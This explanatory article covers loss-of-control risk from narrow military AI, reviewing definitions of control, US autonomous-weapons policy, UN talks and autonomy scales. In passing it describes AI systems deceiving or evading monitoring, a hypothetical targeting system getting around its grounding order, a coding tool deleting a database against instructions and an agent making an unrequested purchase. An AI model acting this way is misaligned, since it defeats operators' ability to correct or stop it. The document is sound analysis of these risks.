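# Loss-of-control risk from narrow military AI systems

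## What loss of control means for a military system

Narrow military AI systems do one job, or a small set of jobs, for an armed force, such as recognising vehicles in video, steering a missile in its last seconds, or intercepting incoming rockets. Some find and attack targets with no further human decision after a crew switches them on. Others analyse data and recommend targets, which a person then approves or rejects. In AI safety research, where the term comes from, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Most writing about it concerns machines far more capable and general than the software in a missile. Whether the term also fits weapons that armies already own depends on how one defines control.

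Suppose a crew launches an attack drone into a square ten kilometres on a side to destroy enemy armoured vehicles. The drone's image-recognition software labels a farm tractor as an armoured vehicle, and the drone dives into it. US policy calls this failure an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. It is less clear whether anyone lost control. The crew chose the area, the time and the type of target, and the drone flew where they sent it and was destroyed in the strike. But if the drone had no radio link, the crew could do nothing after launch to change which vehicle it hit. The answer may also change if forty more drones with the same software are already in the air, because they could make the same mistake.

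### The targeting cycle

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, which together make up the targeting cycle. First, a person or machine finds a possible target, as when a drone's camera picks up a warm, boxy shape near a treeline. The next step is identification, which means judging what the shape is and whose it is. Selection is the decision to attack this object and leave others alone, and it involves questions that a camera may not answer, such as whether the strike is worthwhile. After the attack, somebody assesses the result and decides whether to strike again or look elsewhere. US doctrine for fleeting targets divides much the same sequence into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

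A crew can do any of these steps itself, hand it to the system, or split it between the two. In the example, people did part of the selecting before launch by choosing a class of object and an area, and the drone did the rest by choosing one vehicle. The error arose at identification and persisted because the later steps applied a sound rule (attack armoured vehicles) to a wrong label. The last step does not automatically catch the error either, because a drone that destroys itself on impact cannot inspect the damage. Unless another camera or a patrol checks, the tractor may be recorded as a destroyed enemy vehicle.

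*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives lethal autonomous weapons and self-driving cars as its two examples of AI taking over an entire loop of sensing, deciding and acting.

### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

Self-driving cars are a useful comparison because the field of AI safety has mostly set them aside. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars from its scope, and defines narrow intelligence as the ability to accomplish goals in a narrow domain, such as chess. A general-purpose system can perform, or adapt to, a wide range of tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, makes nearly the same distinction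 between narrow and general-purpose systems.

The line between narrow and general-purpose systems depends on the range of tasks a system can do, not on how dangerous it is or how much it does unaided. A self-driving car is narrow, even though it acts on its own in traffic and can kill people. The line is also less clear than the chess example suggests. Bengio and colleagues count some robot-control models as general-purpose, along with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because people can adapt such models to many uses. Casper and Mindermann want evaluators to test whether general-purpose vision models could help many actors to use and misuse autonomous drones. An engineer could retrain such a vision model on pictures of tanks and install it in the drone of the example. The resulting recogniser would be narrow because it would do only one thing in the field,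 even though it was made from a general-purpose model.

### Definitions that leave weapons out

Several leading definitions of loss of control exclude narrow military systems because they cover only general-purpose AI. RAND, an American research organisation, defined it in a 2025 report on emergency preparedness as "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The experts' statement from the 2025 International Dialogues on AI Safety, a meeting in Shanghai, refers to "general-purpose AI systems" that operate outside anyone's control and pose catastrophic and existential risks. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collected these and other definitions and found no agreement on how capable a system must be or whether people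 can ever regain control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also limits loss of control to general-purpose AI systems. Bengio and colleagues define it as scenarios in which one or more such systems operate outside of anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition covered the same class of systems but used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues had pointed out that this left unclear whether cases where recovery is costly but possible would count. The 2026 definition includes those cases, although the report's executive summary keeps the older phrase.

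The reason for the exclusion is that the scenarios Bengio and colleagues have in mind require a combination of capabilities that could undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives the system the opportunity. The capabilities they list include deception, inferring what people believe, evading monitoring and self-replication. A vehicle recogniser has none of these. They treat present-day AI that merely behaves in unintended ways as a reliability problem, in a separate section. On this account the tractor strike is not a loss of control, both because the drone is narrow and because its mistake did not undermine anybody's oversight. Deployment is the one condition that a weapon readily meets, since an armed drone already has the access and permission to do harm.

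All of this concerns what Bengio and colleagues call active loss of control. They distinguish it from a passive kind, in which people rely so heavily on AI for decisions that human control erodes without any machine resisting it. Casper and Mindermann include the passive kind in their definition. It is the more immediate concern for armies, because an officer who approves every target that software recommends, without checking, has given up some control even though the software worked as designed.

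These definitions mark out a subject for study and do not establish that people cannot lose control of a narrow weapon. Other definitions do not exclude narrow systems. The one in a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 includes, among other things, behaviour contrary to instructions, operation beyond the intended scope, the subversion of shutdown mechanisms and unpredictable behaviour harmful to humanity. Taken by itself, behaviour contrary to instructions covers the tractor, but it also covers many ordinary software faults, so it is a poor guide to what deserves alarm.

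The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* comes closer to how an armed force might define loss of control. It defines it as a system diverging so far from authorised constraints that the human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert unwanted outcomes. This definition is difficult to apply to weapons for two reasons. First, if the crew's orders allowed an attack on anything the software classed as armoured, the drone arguably stayed within its authorised constraints when it hit the tractor. Second, no one can revert an explosion. Gunners cannot recall an artillery shell after firing it either, and few people would say they had lost control of it. A second definition in the same paper avoids part of this problem because it requires that the operator be unable to return the system, rather than the outcome, to a previous safe state. Under that definition,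 a crew that can ground its remaining drones has not lost control, even though it cannot undo the strike on the tractor.

Defence institutions used the phrase "loss of control" long before this debate, and for different events. Stix and colleagues found official documents in which it refers to an adversary gaining control of an autonomous or nuclear weapon, to lost or stolen information, to mishaps and near-mishaps in air combat, and to interference with command and control. In aviation rules, it also covers a remote pilot who cannot command an unmanned aircraft. Most of these meanings don't cover a machine whose own decisions cause the problem. A captured drone, for example, may work exactly as designed while an adversary operates it. An officer and an AI researcher can therefore agree that loss of control is a serious danger while thinking of different events.

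### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues grade loss-of-control events on two axes instead of drawing one boundary. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both preventing the AI system from taking further unintended actions and halting the damaging process it has set off. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall, rather than standing the fallen ones up again.

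To place real examples on the axes, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They then distinguished three degrees. Deviation means some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily. Bounded loss of control means great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. The literature contained no concrete scenario small enough to be a deviation, so they treat deviation as falling short of loss of control. Their examples of deviation are an AI coding tool that deleted a company's database against instructions and an AI agent that bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest offer.

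The tractor strike belongs with these, but their own example of the bounded degree is an AI system that escalates a military conflict and sets off mutual bombing. That would be devastating, yet in most cases it could eventually be contained, or at least confined to one region. They also list the military among the high-stakes settings where an AI system's access and permissions should be limited. They allow that the trigger may be a pure malfunction, with no misaligned goal behind it, so a narrow weapon system would not need to deceive anyone to take part in a serious loss of control.

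The scale fits weapons imperfectly. The line between deviation and bounded loss is about $1.4 billion, which Stix and colleagues derived from a US government threshold for national-level events. The exact figure hardly matters for their own twelve scenarios, because the cheapest cost around $30 billion. But a drone that sank a friendly destroyer could cross the line because of the ship's price, while one that killed fifty people in a village would probably stay under it. Stix and colleagues also used the same cost estimate for both axes, so all twelve points lie on a diagonal and the chart has no example of an event that is severe and brief, as a single mistaken strike often is.

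Still, the idea of persistence separates two cases that the word "failure" covers. After the first drone hits the tractor, the crew may see the video, recall the other forty and correct the software. Or they may have no video, or no link to the forty. The first strike is identical in both cases, but only the second gives much reason to speak of lost control. Stix and colleagues caution that an event can cascade from one degree to the next, and that people may not be able to say when control was lost.

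### Control as setting and reaching goals

All of these definitions take for granted what control is. Chin and colleagues object to this, and start from the person or organisation that has control rather than from the machine. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. They call whoever sets the goal an entity, and whatever the entity uses to reach it a system. In the example, the crew is the entity, and the system includes the drone, the radio links, the maps and the crew's own procedures.

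This differs from military usage, in which control commonly means a commander's authority over the activities of subordinate organisations. An officer can have full authority over a drone unit but little control in Chin and colleagues' sense, if the unit obeys every order and still keeps destroying the wrong vehicles.

Four conditions have to hold, and each can fail in its own way.

- **Goal-setting.** The entity must be able to set goals and also to change them. If a ceasefire begins ten minutes after launch and the crew cannot reach the drone, it goes on pursuing a goal that its crew has dropped. Chin and colleagues mention an AI system operating somewhere far away, which nobody can turn off, as one way to lose this ability.
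- **A working control loop.** The system must sense its surroundings, decide and act, and then sense again to find out what its action did. The mislabelled tractor is a failure in this loop. So is a lack of damage reports. A civilian parallel is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and neither classified her correctly nor predicted her path.
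- **Enough capacity to respond.** Chin and colleagues take this from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, whose law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs as wide a range of responses as there are disturbances to counter. A missile defence that can stop any one missile may fail against a thousand at once. Capacity that goes unused does not help either. In 2014 the Swiss air force flew only in business hours, so when an incident occurred outside them Switzerland had to call on the French and the Italians.
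- **Aligned sub-goals.** The goals of the parts must serve the goals of the whole. If a headquarters rates its drone units by the number of vehicles destroyed, and wants the number only as a sign of progress in the war, a unit can raise its score by hitting anything with wheels.

Meeting one of the last two conditions can make the other harder to meet. A tighter rule, such as an instruction to attack only at very high confidence, keeps the drone closer to its commander's intent but narrows what it can do, so it attacks fewer tractors by mistake and misses more tanks. Chin and colleagues regard some control as lost whenever any of the four conditions fails, and they stress that the loss always depends on whose control and which level of goal is meant. A crew may lose control of one drone while the brigade keeps control of the battle, though the brigade may lose control too if enough such failures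 add up.

Whether a system counts as under control depends largely on the word "reliably", which Chin and colleagues deliberately leave to whoever sets the goal. Suppose a commander accepts that nineteen strikes in twenty will hit the right kind of vehicle. Ten wrong hits in 200 launches are then roughly what the commander expected, and no single one of them shows a loss of control. Suppose the enemy then hides its armour and leaves decoys in the open, so that only four strikes in five hit the right kind of vehicle. There will now be about forty wrong hits, but if damage reports are poor, the commander will go on believing there are ten. Every drone still obeys its orders and the off switch still works, but the commander has lost control over the goal, and nobody has a reason to press the switch.

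On this view, a machine needs very little intelligence for people to lose control. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI can cause a loss of control even if it falls far short of superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability. They also conclude that such events have long been possible. People can lose some control without the AI gaining any.

The definition is broad. A battery that runs out of interceptors has lost control in this sense, even if it contains no AI. A weapon that works exactly as its owner intends also takes control away from somebody, because Chin and colleagues list the killing of combatants by autonomous weapons among the ways AI can end a person's ability to set goals at all. The claim that an army has lost control of a weapon is therefore not very informative unless it specifies who lost control, over which goal, and for how long. Duration is what Stix and colleagues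 call persistence. The two accounts are more useful together, because one can use the four conditions to locate the fault and the two axes to measure how much it matters.

Four properties of a weapon need to be assessed separately, because a weapon can raise concern on one and not on another. The first is how much the system decides, which can range from attacking a single vehicle that a person has picked out to attacking any vehicle of a given class within a large area. The second is whether it pursues a goal, meaning it would change its behaviour to get around an obstacle, including one its own crew had put there. The third is whether people can stop it, which depends on a working link, enough time, and somebody noticing the problem. The fourth is how far the harm can spread, which depends on how many copies share the same fault and how the other side responds. An ordinary landmine explodes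 without any human decision at that moment and is very hard to call off, but it pursues no goal and does its damage within a few metres. Software that recommends targets formally leaves every decision to a person, and an officer can switch it off at any time, but one error in it could affect every strike its users approve.

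## How autonomy in weapons is defined and measured

Autonomy, the degree to which a weapon operates without human decisions, is the property that governments have tried hardest to define. The United States has had a public policy on it, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sorts weapons into categories, and its wording is used well beyond the Pentagon.

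### Who selects the target

The directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons count as autonomous. Their operators can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the weapon can fire without their approval. The glossary also defines an operator as a person, so the judgement left to the operator is always a human one, as Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by AWS*.

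The drone in the tractor example is an autonomous weapon because the crew chose only a square of ground and a class of vehicle, and the drone picked which vehicle to hit. Suppose instead that the drone had sent back video, a gunner had drawn a box around one vehicle on the screen, and the drone had then dived at that vehicle, using the same recognition software to keep it in view. The drone would then be semi-autonomous because a person picked the vehicle, even though its software would be no simpler and the strike would be just as wrong if the gunner also mistook the tractor for a tank.

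The Pentagon's definition depends on whether the operator decides what to attack, regardless of how intelligent the machine is. If the operator keeps that decision, a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones already selected, choose when to fire and steer itself in at the end. Those functions could require very advanced software. The Israeli Harpy, a drone dating from the early 1990s, circles over an area until it recognises an enemy radar's signals, then dives into the radar. Yet Noah Tan considers the Harpy arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026).

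Homing missiles that find their target only after launch are harder to classify, because nobody is watching when the seeker, the sensor in the missile's nose, locks on. The Department of Defense still counts them as semi-autonomous, relying on crews to follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the area the seeker searches when it switches on. Whether a missile fits the category therefore depends partly on what else is near the target. A crew that fires at a lone warship on an empty sea has selected the target in any ordinary sense, but if it fires the same missile at that ship in a crowded strait, the seeker may determine which ship is hit.

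The definitions also mix what a weapon can do with what its owner means it to do. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select targets, and semi-autonomous if its owner intends it to engage only targets an operator has selected. Some weapons fit both descriptions. Tan mentions the Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although the chief executive of its maker, Anduril, said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to strike. In such a case, the difference between the two categories may be a software setting or a standing order. American commanders need fresh approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that changes its category, but nobody can check whether they have complied by inspecting the hardware.

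The directive's guidelines aim to reduce unintended engagements. The glossary defines these by their result, which can be a strike on the wrong people or objects, or collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The cause may be a coding error, jamming, a decoy or a human mistake. The definition applies whether or not anyone could have stopped the weapon, so it covers a strike by a gunner who misreads a screen as well as one by a swarm that nobody can recall. The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, so it does not aim for zero. Chin and colleagues similarly leave the meaning of "reliably" open.

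### A tank formation that scatters

The glossary describes a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. It excludes general classes of targets and specific types of target, such as one model of tank.

Tan tests this with the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm to strike a formation of enemy tanks twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance detects it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to find cover. Tan finds it uncertain whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one, even inside the area it was sent to search. He thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgement that began with the original selection. If the strikes then violate the law of war, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the first target would bear responsibility.

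Suppose an operator selects nine tanks for a drone swarm to attack, and the swarm launches twenty minutes later. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres before the launch alone, so when the swarm arrives the nine could be anywhere in a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. If three tanks of the same model from another unit are also in that circle, and all twelve are equally easy to find, a drone that attacks the first one it meets has a one in four chance of hitting a tank that nobody selected. That tank may be a lawful target. But the operator also judged the surroundings, and found the attack acceptable because the tanks were on an empty road. One of them may now be beside a school.

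The glossary resolves more of this than Tan acknowledges. A drone that looks for any tank of the right model is matching a type of target, which the glossary explicitly excludes. From that point the swarm is operating as an autonomous weapon, whatever the operator selected earlier. If a second aircraft had kept all nine tanks in view and passed their positions to the swarm, the drones would be attacking only those nine, and the group would arguably still be discrete even though it had scattered. The operator could also select targets again from live video. The directive favours that kind of solution because it requires weapons to finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits that fit the commander's intentions, or else to break off or get more input from the operator.

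Tan is right that a gap remains between these cases. The directive sets no time limit after which a selection expires, and no distance beyond which the members of a group no longer count as one. Suppose the second aircraft loses track of a tank under some trees and detects a tank coming out the other side a minute later. It is probably the same tank, but the rules don't specify what level of confidence the software's match must reach.

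### What the directive leaves out and what it sends to review

The directive does not apply to mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities, or autonomous systems that are not weapons. Some of these exclusions are easy to understand, since an ordinary shell does not select a target, but others cover things that people might well lose control of. Nobody chooses the person who steps on a mine, and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told the AFP journalists Rabechault and Zamora, in *'A moral red line'?*, that an anti-personnel mine is an autonomous weapon in that sense. A hostile program that copies itself between networks can reach machines that its makers never chose. Software that recommends targets is not itself a weapon, so the directive does not cover it, even if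 every strike in a campaign begins with its list.

Most of the remaining autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree before formal development begins. For the second approval, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. They must verify, among many other things, that the design accounts for risks to non-targets, that trained operators can switch functions on and off, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

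Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review if they are not intended to operate autonomously in any mode. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or massed attack are exempt if they select only equipment as targets, not people. The 2023 text extends this exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as jammers, are also exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The tractor drone would therefore need review by the senior officials, while a warship's automatic gun would not. There are good reasons for this difference, since the gun has a narrow set of targets and its crew is close by. Still, the defensive exemption relies on operators to supervise engagements in which they may have only seconds to act.

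Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Tan, US diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level of judgement varies with the circumstances. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack, although a department official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* maintained that under it a human operator has always been "in the loop". A crew that thinks hard about where and when to launch a drone might meet the standard even if it has no control over the drone after launch.

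Outsiders know what the reviewers have to check, but without a list of approvals and refusals they cannot easily tell how strict the review is in practice. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### The 2026 changes in US policy

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. It is unconfirmed whether the update appeared or what it changed. In November, Rabechault and Zamora still gave "appropriate levels of human judgement" as the American position,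 but a new version could easily have kept that phrase.

The memorandum leans towards faster adoption, but it also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. By that definition, a drone without a radio link is uncontrollable from the moment of launch, although its owner may be able to monitor and correct the fleet as a whole. The White House also wants to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or make material changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement protects the government's own control, so a manufacturer's remote off switch would count as a threat.

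In April 2026 the Pentagon also approved, without announcing it, a revised doctrine for joint targeting, the official procedure by which the US armed forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg News obtained the unpublished text, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries its report. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and foresees a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

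Under the directive, AI that starts an attack while a person monitors it would be an operator-supervised weapon. But the "actions" in the passage could be much more limited than an attack. Targeting includes pointing cameras, comparing reports and proposing targets, and software can start any of these on its own without using force. The passage is also a forecast in a chapter on the future, and it does not exempt any weapon from senior review. It matters because it shows that planners now think people will probably monitor AI actions rather than initiate them.

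The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode does both, so the statement is hard to reconcile with the directive unless "AI technologies" excludes older computer-controlled weapons.

Both Tan and the CSIS analysis conclude that the definitions should cover more than the individual weapon. Tan wants the update to specify how AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step actions would be classified. The CSIS proposal goes further and would treat the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would bring software that recommends targets under the rules, but it would also make it much harder to say where a weapon ends.

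### The Red Cross and United Nations definitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and apply force to targets without further human intervention. This is close to the American wording, but the ICRC also explains how the system selects targets. As Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises it, sensors detect characteristics such as heat, movement, shape or speed, and the system compares them with a target profile that somebody has defined in advance. The person who launches the weapon may know the profile without knowing which object will match it. The tractor matched the profile of an armoured vehicle closely enough for the drone to strike. A mine also has a target profile, but a very crude one that any sufficient weight on its plate will match.

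The ICRC defines autonomous weapons broadly, but it wants a treaty to prohibit only those that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. A missile-defence gun could therefore count as an autonomous weapon and remain legal.

The United Nations talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which regulates or bans weapons that states consider indiscriminate or too injurious. After more than a decade of discussion, its 128 member states agreed on a non-binding text on the night of 4 September 2026, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The international lawyer Aurel Sari sets out the new definition in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and other technology "operating together",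 which between them can identify a target, choose it and attack it with fatal results without a human operator stepping in.

An earlier draft by the expert group that ran the talks, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), differed in three relevant ways. First, its main sentence did not include the later text's condition about loss of life. Read literally, that condition might exclude a weapon that can only destroy unmanned equipment, which both the American and the Red Cross definitions cover. Second, the draft stated that a system is not excluded just because a human operator sets the parameters of the target. The tractor drone's crew set such parameters, so this clause would keep the drone from being excluded on that ground. Third, the draft required the weapon and its components to be "functionally integrated".

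Sari thinks the loss of that last phrase could matter a good deal. He argues that under the old wording, a component belonged to the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without it. Under the new wording, a changing network of sensors, analysis software and launchers may qualify, and nobody may be able to say in advance which parts make up the weapon. Some parts that are not themselves weapons could then need the legal review that international law prescribes for new weapons. The chair of the talks had told delegates on 31 August that the new phrase means the same as the old one and only avoids terms they might understand differently, but Sari doubts this.

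If Sari is right, the definition may cover some decision-support software, largely unintentionally. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had found that an earlier draft would not cover such software. Under the new text, a program that passes targets directly to an autonomous weapon might count as a component of it. The same program would not be covered if it passed them to an officer who then decided on each strike, because a human would have intervened. This holds whether the officer examines the recommendation or approves it without checking.

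The ICRC (2026) had urged states in August not to weaken the definition in the July draft, which it called workable. In the final session, states cut more from the text around the definition than from the definition itself. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes. The final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to the design and development of weapons. It still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, but an engineer would need those four properties to provide that control. After Turkey accepted the text, its delegate called the definition descriptive and said, according to a UN transcript, that the references to control should not be read as requiring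 constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

The treaty's review conference considered the text in November and gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. It did not mandate negotiations on a treaty, which the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to conclude by the end of 2026. The conference works by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee resolution calling for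 negotiations.

### Scales of autonomy

Lawyers and diplomats need to know whether a weapon falls inside a category, while engineers have more often tried to measure autonomy by degrees. The oldest scale still in wide use comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who devised it in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. From level 7 the computer acts first and may report afterward. It always reports at level 7, reports only when asked at level 8, and decides whether to report at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

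Three weapons illustrate the scale's uses and limits: an anti-tank missile whose gunner locks it onto one vehicle before firing; an anti-radar loitering munition like the Harpy; and a point-defence gun, a radar-guided cannon that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they reach a ship.

After launch, the missile and the loitering munition are both at level 10, because each flies and strikes without further human input. The gun in automatic mode is at about level 6, since the crew has a few seconds to stop it. The missile therefore ranks as more autonomous than the gun, even though a person chose the missile's target and nobody chose the gun's. Rating the missile 1 for choosing the target and 10 for flying to it would give an average of 5.5, which describes neither function. In 2000, Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens addressed this problem by rating four functions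 separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting.

In the 2000s, a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework. It rates a system on three axes: its independence from human operators, the complexity of its mission, and the difficulty of its surroundings. All three weapons score high or fairly high on independence and low on mission complexity. The gun's surroundings are simple on the open sea but much less so near a coast with airliners overhead, so its score can change during a voyage.

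Combining the axes into one number gives strange results here too. Suppose the loitering munition scores 9 for independence, 2 for mission and 4 for surroundings, an average of 5. An unarmed robot that searches collapsed buildings with frequent help from its operator might score 4, 7 and 10, an average of 7. This ranking is a poor guide to which machine could kill someone without a person's decision, though it may be useful to a buyer of robots.

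Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group behind the 2012 directive, and Michael Horowitz proposed a different set of dimensions in 2015. These are the command relationship between person and machine, the machine's complexity, and the type of decision it automates. The command relationship has three forms: the machine waits for a person's approval (a human "in the loop"), acts while a person supervises ("on the loop"), or acts with no chance of intervention ("out of the loop"). Scharre and Horowitz treat the dimensions as independent, so a simple machine such as a mine can act with nobody in the loop. This scheme comes closest to the directive because the type of decision separates the missile, which automates steering, from the other two weapons, which automate the choice of target.

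In a 2025 scheme for AI agents in general, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel describe a system by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, without combining them into a total. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the capacity to perceive and change an environment, and it counts for more when that environment is the physical world. Goal complexity rises as a system handles harder goals and breaks them down into more steps. Generality is the range of tasks and settings the system can work in.

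| | Homing missile | Anti-radar loitering munition | Point-defence gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous | Operator-supervised |
| Sheridan and Verplank | 1 for choosing the target, 10 after launch | 10 after launch | About 6 in automatic mode, 5 if the crew must approve |
| ALFUS: independence, mission, surroundings | High after launch, low, medium | High, low, medium | Fairly high, low, low on the open sea |
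| Scharre and Horowitz: command, complexity, decision | In the loop, medium, how to reach a chosen target | Out of the loop, low, which radar to attack and when | On the loop, medium, which missile to shoot and when |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Low, high but local, very low, very low | High, high but local, low, very low | Medium, high but local, low, very low |

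These ratings are judgements, and a specialist could change several of them by a step, but the pattern in the last row would remain. All three weapons have a violent effect on the physical world and very little goal complexity or generality. An AI agent that writes and runs software has nearly the opposite profile, with broad abilities, long chains of sub-goals and effects that mostly stay inside computers. A single score for "how agentic" a system is could place the weapons and the software agent close together or far apart, depending on how the parts were weighted, and would obscure that they are dangerous for different reasons.

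### What task length measures

Researchers who study software agents often use a measure called the time horizon, which none of these schemes includes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in 2025. Its researchers record how long skilled people need for a range of tasks, give the same tasks to a model, and calculate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

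Time horizons measure whether a system can keep a long piece of work on course, an ability that is assumed in autonomy scales. If a system gets each step right with probability *p* and cannot repair its mistakes, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. When *p* is 99 per cent, the chance of finishing falls to one half after about 69 steps. When *p* is 99.9 per cent, that takes about 693 steps. Improving reliability at each step by less than one percentage point therefore makes the feasible task about ten times longer, and a system that notices and corrects its errors can complete even longer tasks. Because time horizons come from tests, they can also show change from one model to the next. A level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes how people have arranged the work, so it would stay the same if the computer's decisions became twice as good.

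A long time horizon does not give a system authority to act without human approval. An agent able to do a day's work may still need a person's permission for every command, while a mine can detonate without anyone's permission. The measure hardly makes sense for the three weapons. No person could do the gun's job by hand, so there is no human time to compare it with, and a missile flight that lasts under a minute can do more harm than a week of programming. Task length becomes informative when the work itself is long, as when software gathers reports, drafts a plan of attack, checks it against the available aircraft and revises it as the situation changes.

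## Whether a weapon pursues goals

Autonomy is separate from goal-directedness, which is the degree to which one can explain a system's behaviour as choosing actions for their effect on some outcome. A buried landmine acts with no human input, but it does not wait for a more valuable victim or move to another path if people stop using the one it is on. A chess program is goal-directed because it searches a huge number of continuations for ones that end in checkmate and changes its plan when the opponent makes an unexpected move, but it harms nobody because it can only move pieces on a board.

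People can lose control of a machine that has no goal, as Chin and colleagues argue, but a goal adds another way for this to happen. When a crew grounds a drone that mistakes tractors for tanks, the fault remains unchanged until an engineer finds it. A system that chose its actions to increase the number of targets destroyed might try to get around the grounding order, because being grounded would reduce that number. Most research on that danger concerns machines far more capable than a missile, so its relevance to a weapon depends on which of its assumptions the weapon meets.

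### Tools and agents

The distinction between a tool and an agent combines two independent questions. The first is whether the system acts on the world itself or a person has to act on its output. The second is whether it changes its behaviour to reach an outcome or turns inputs into outputs in a fixed way.

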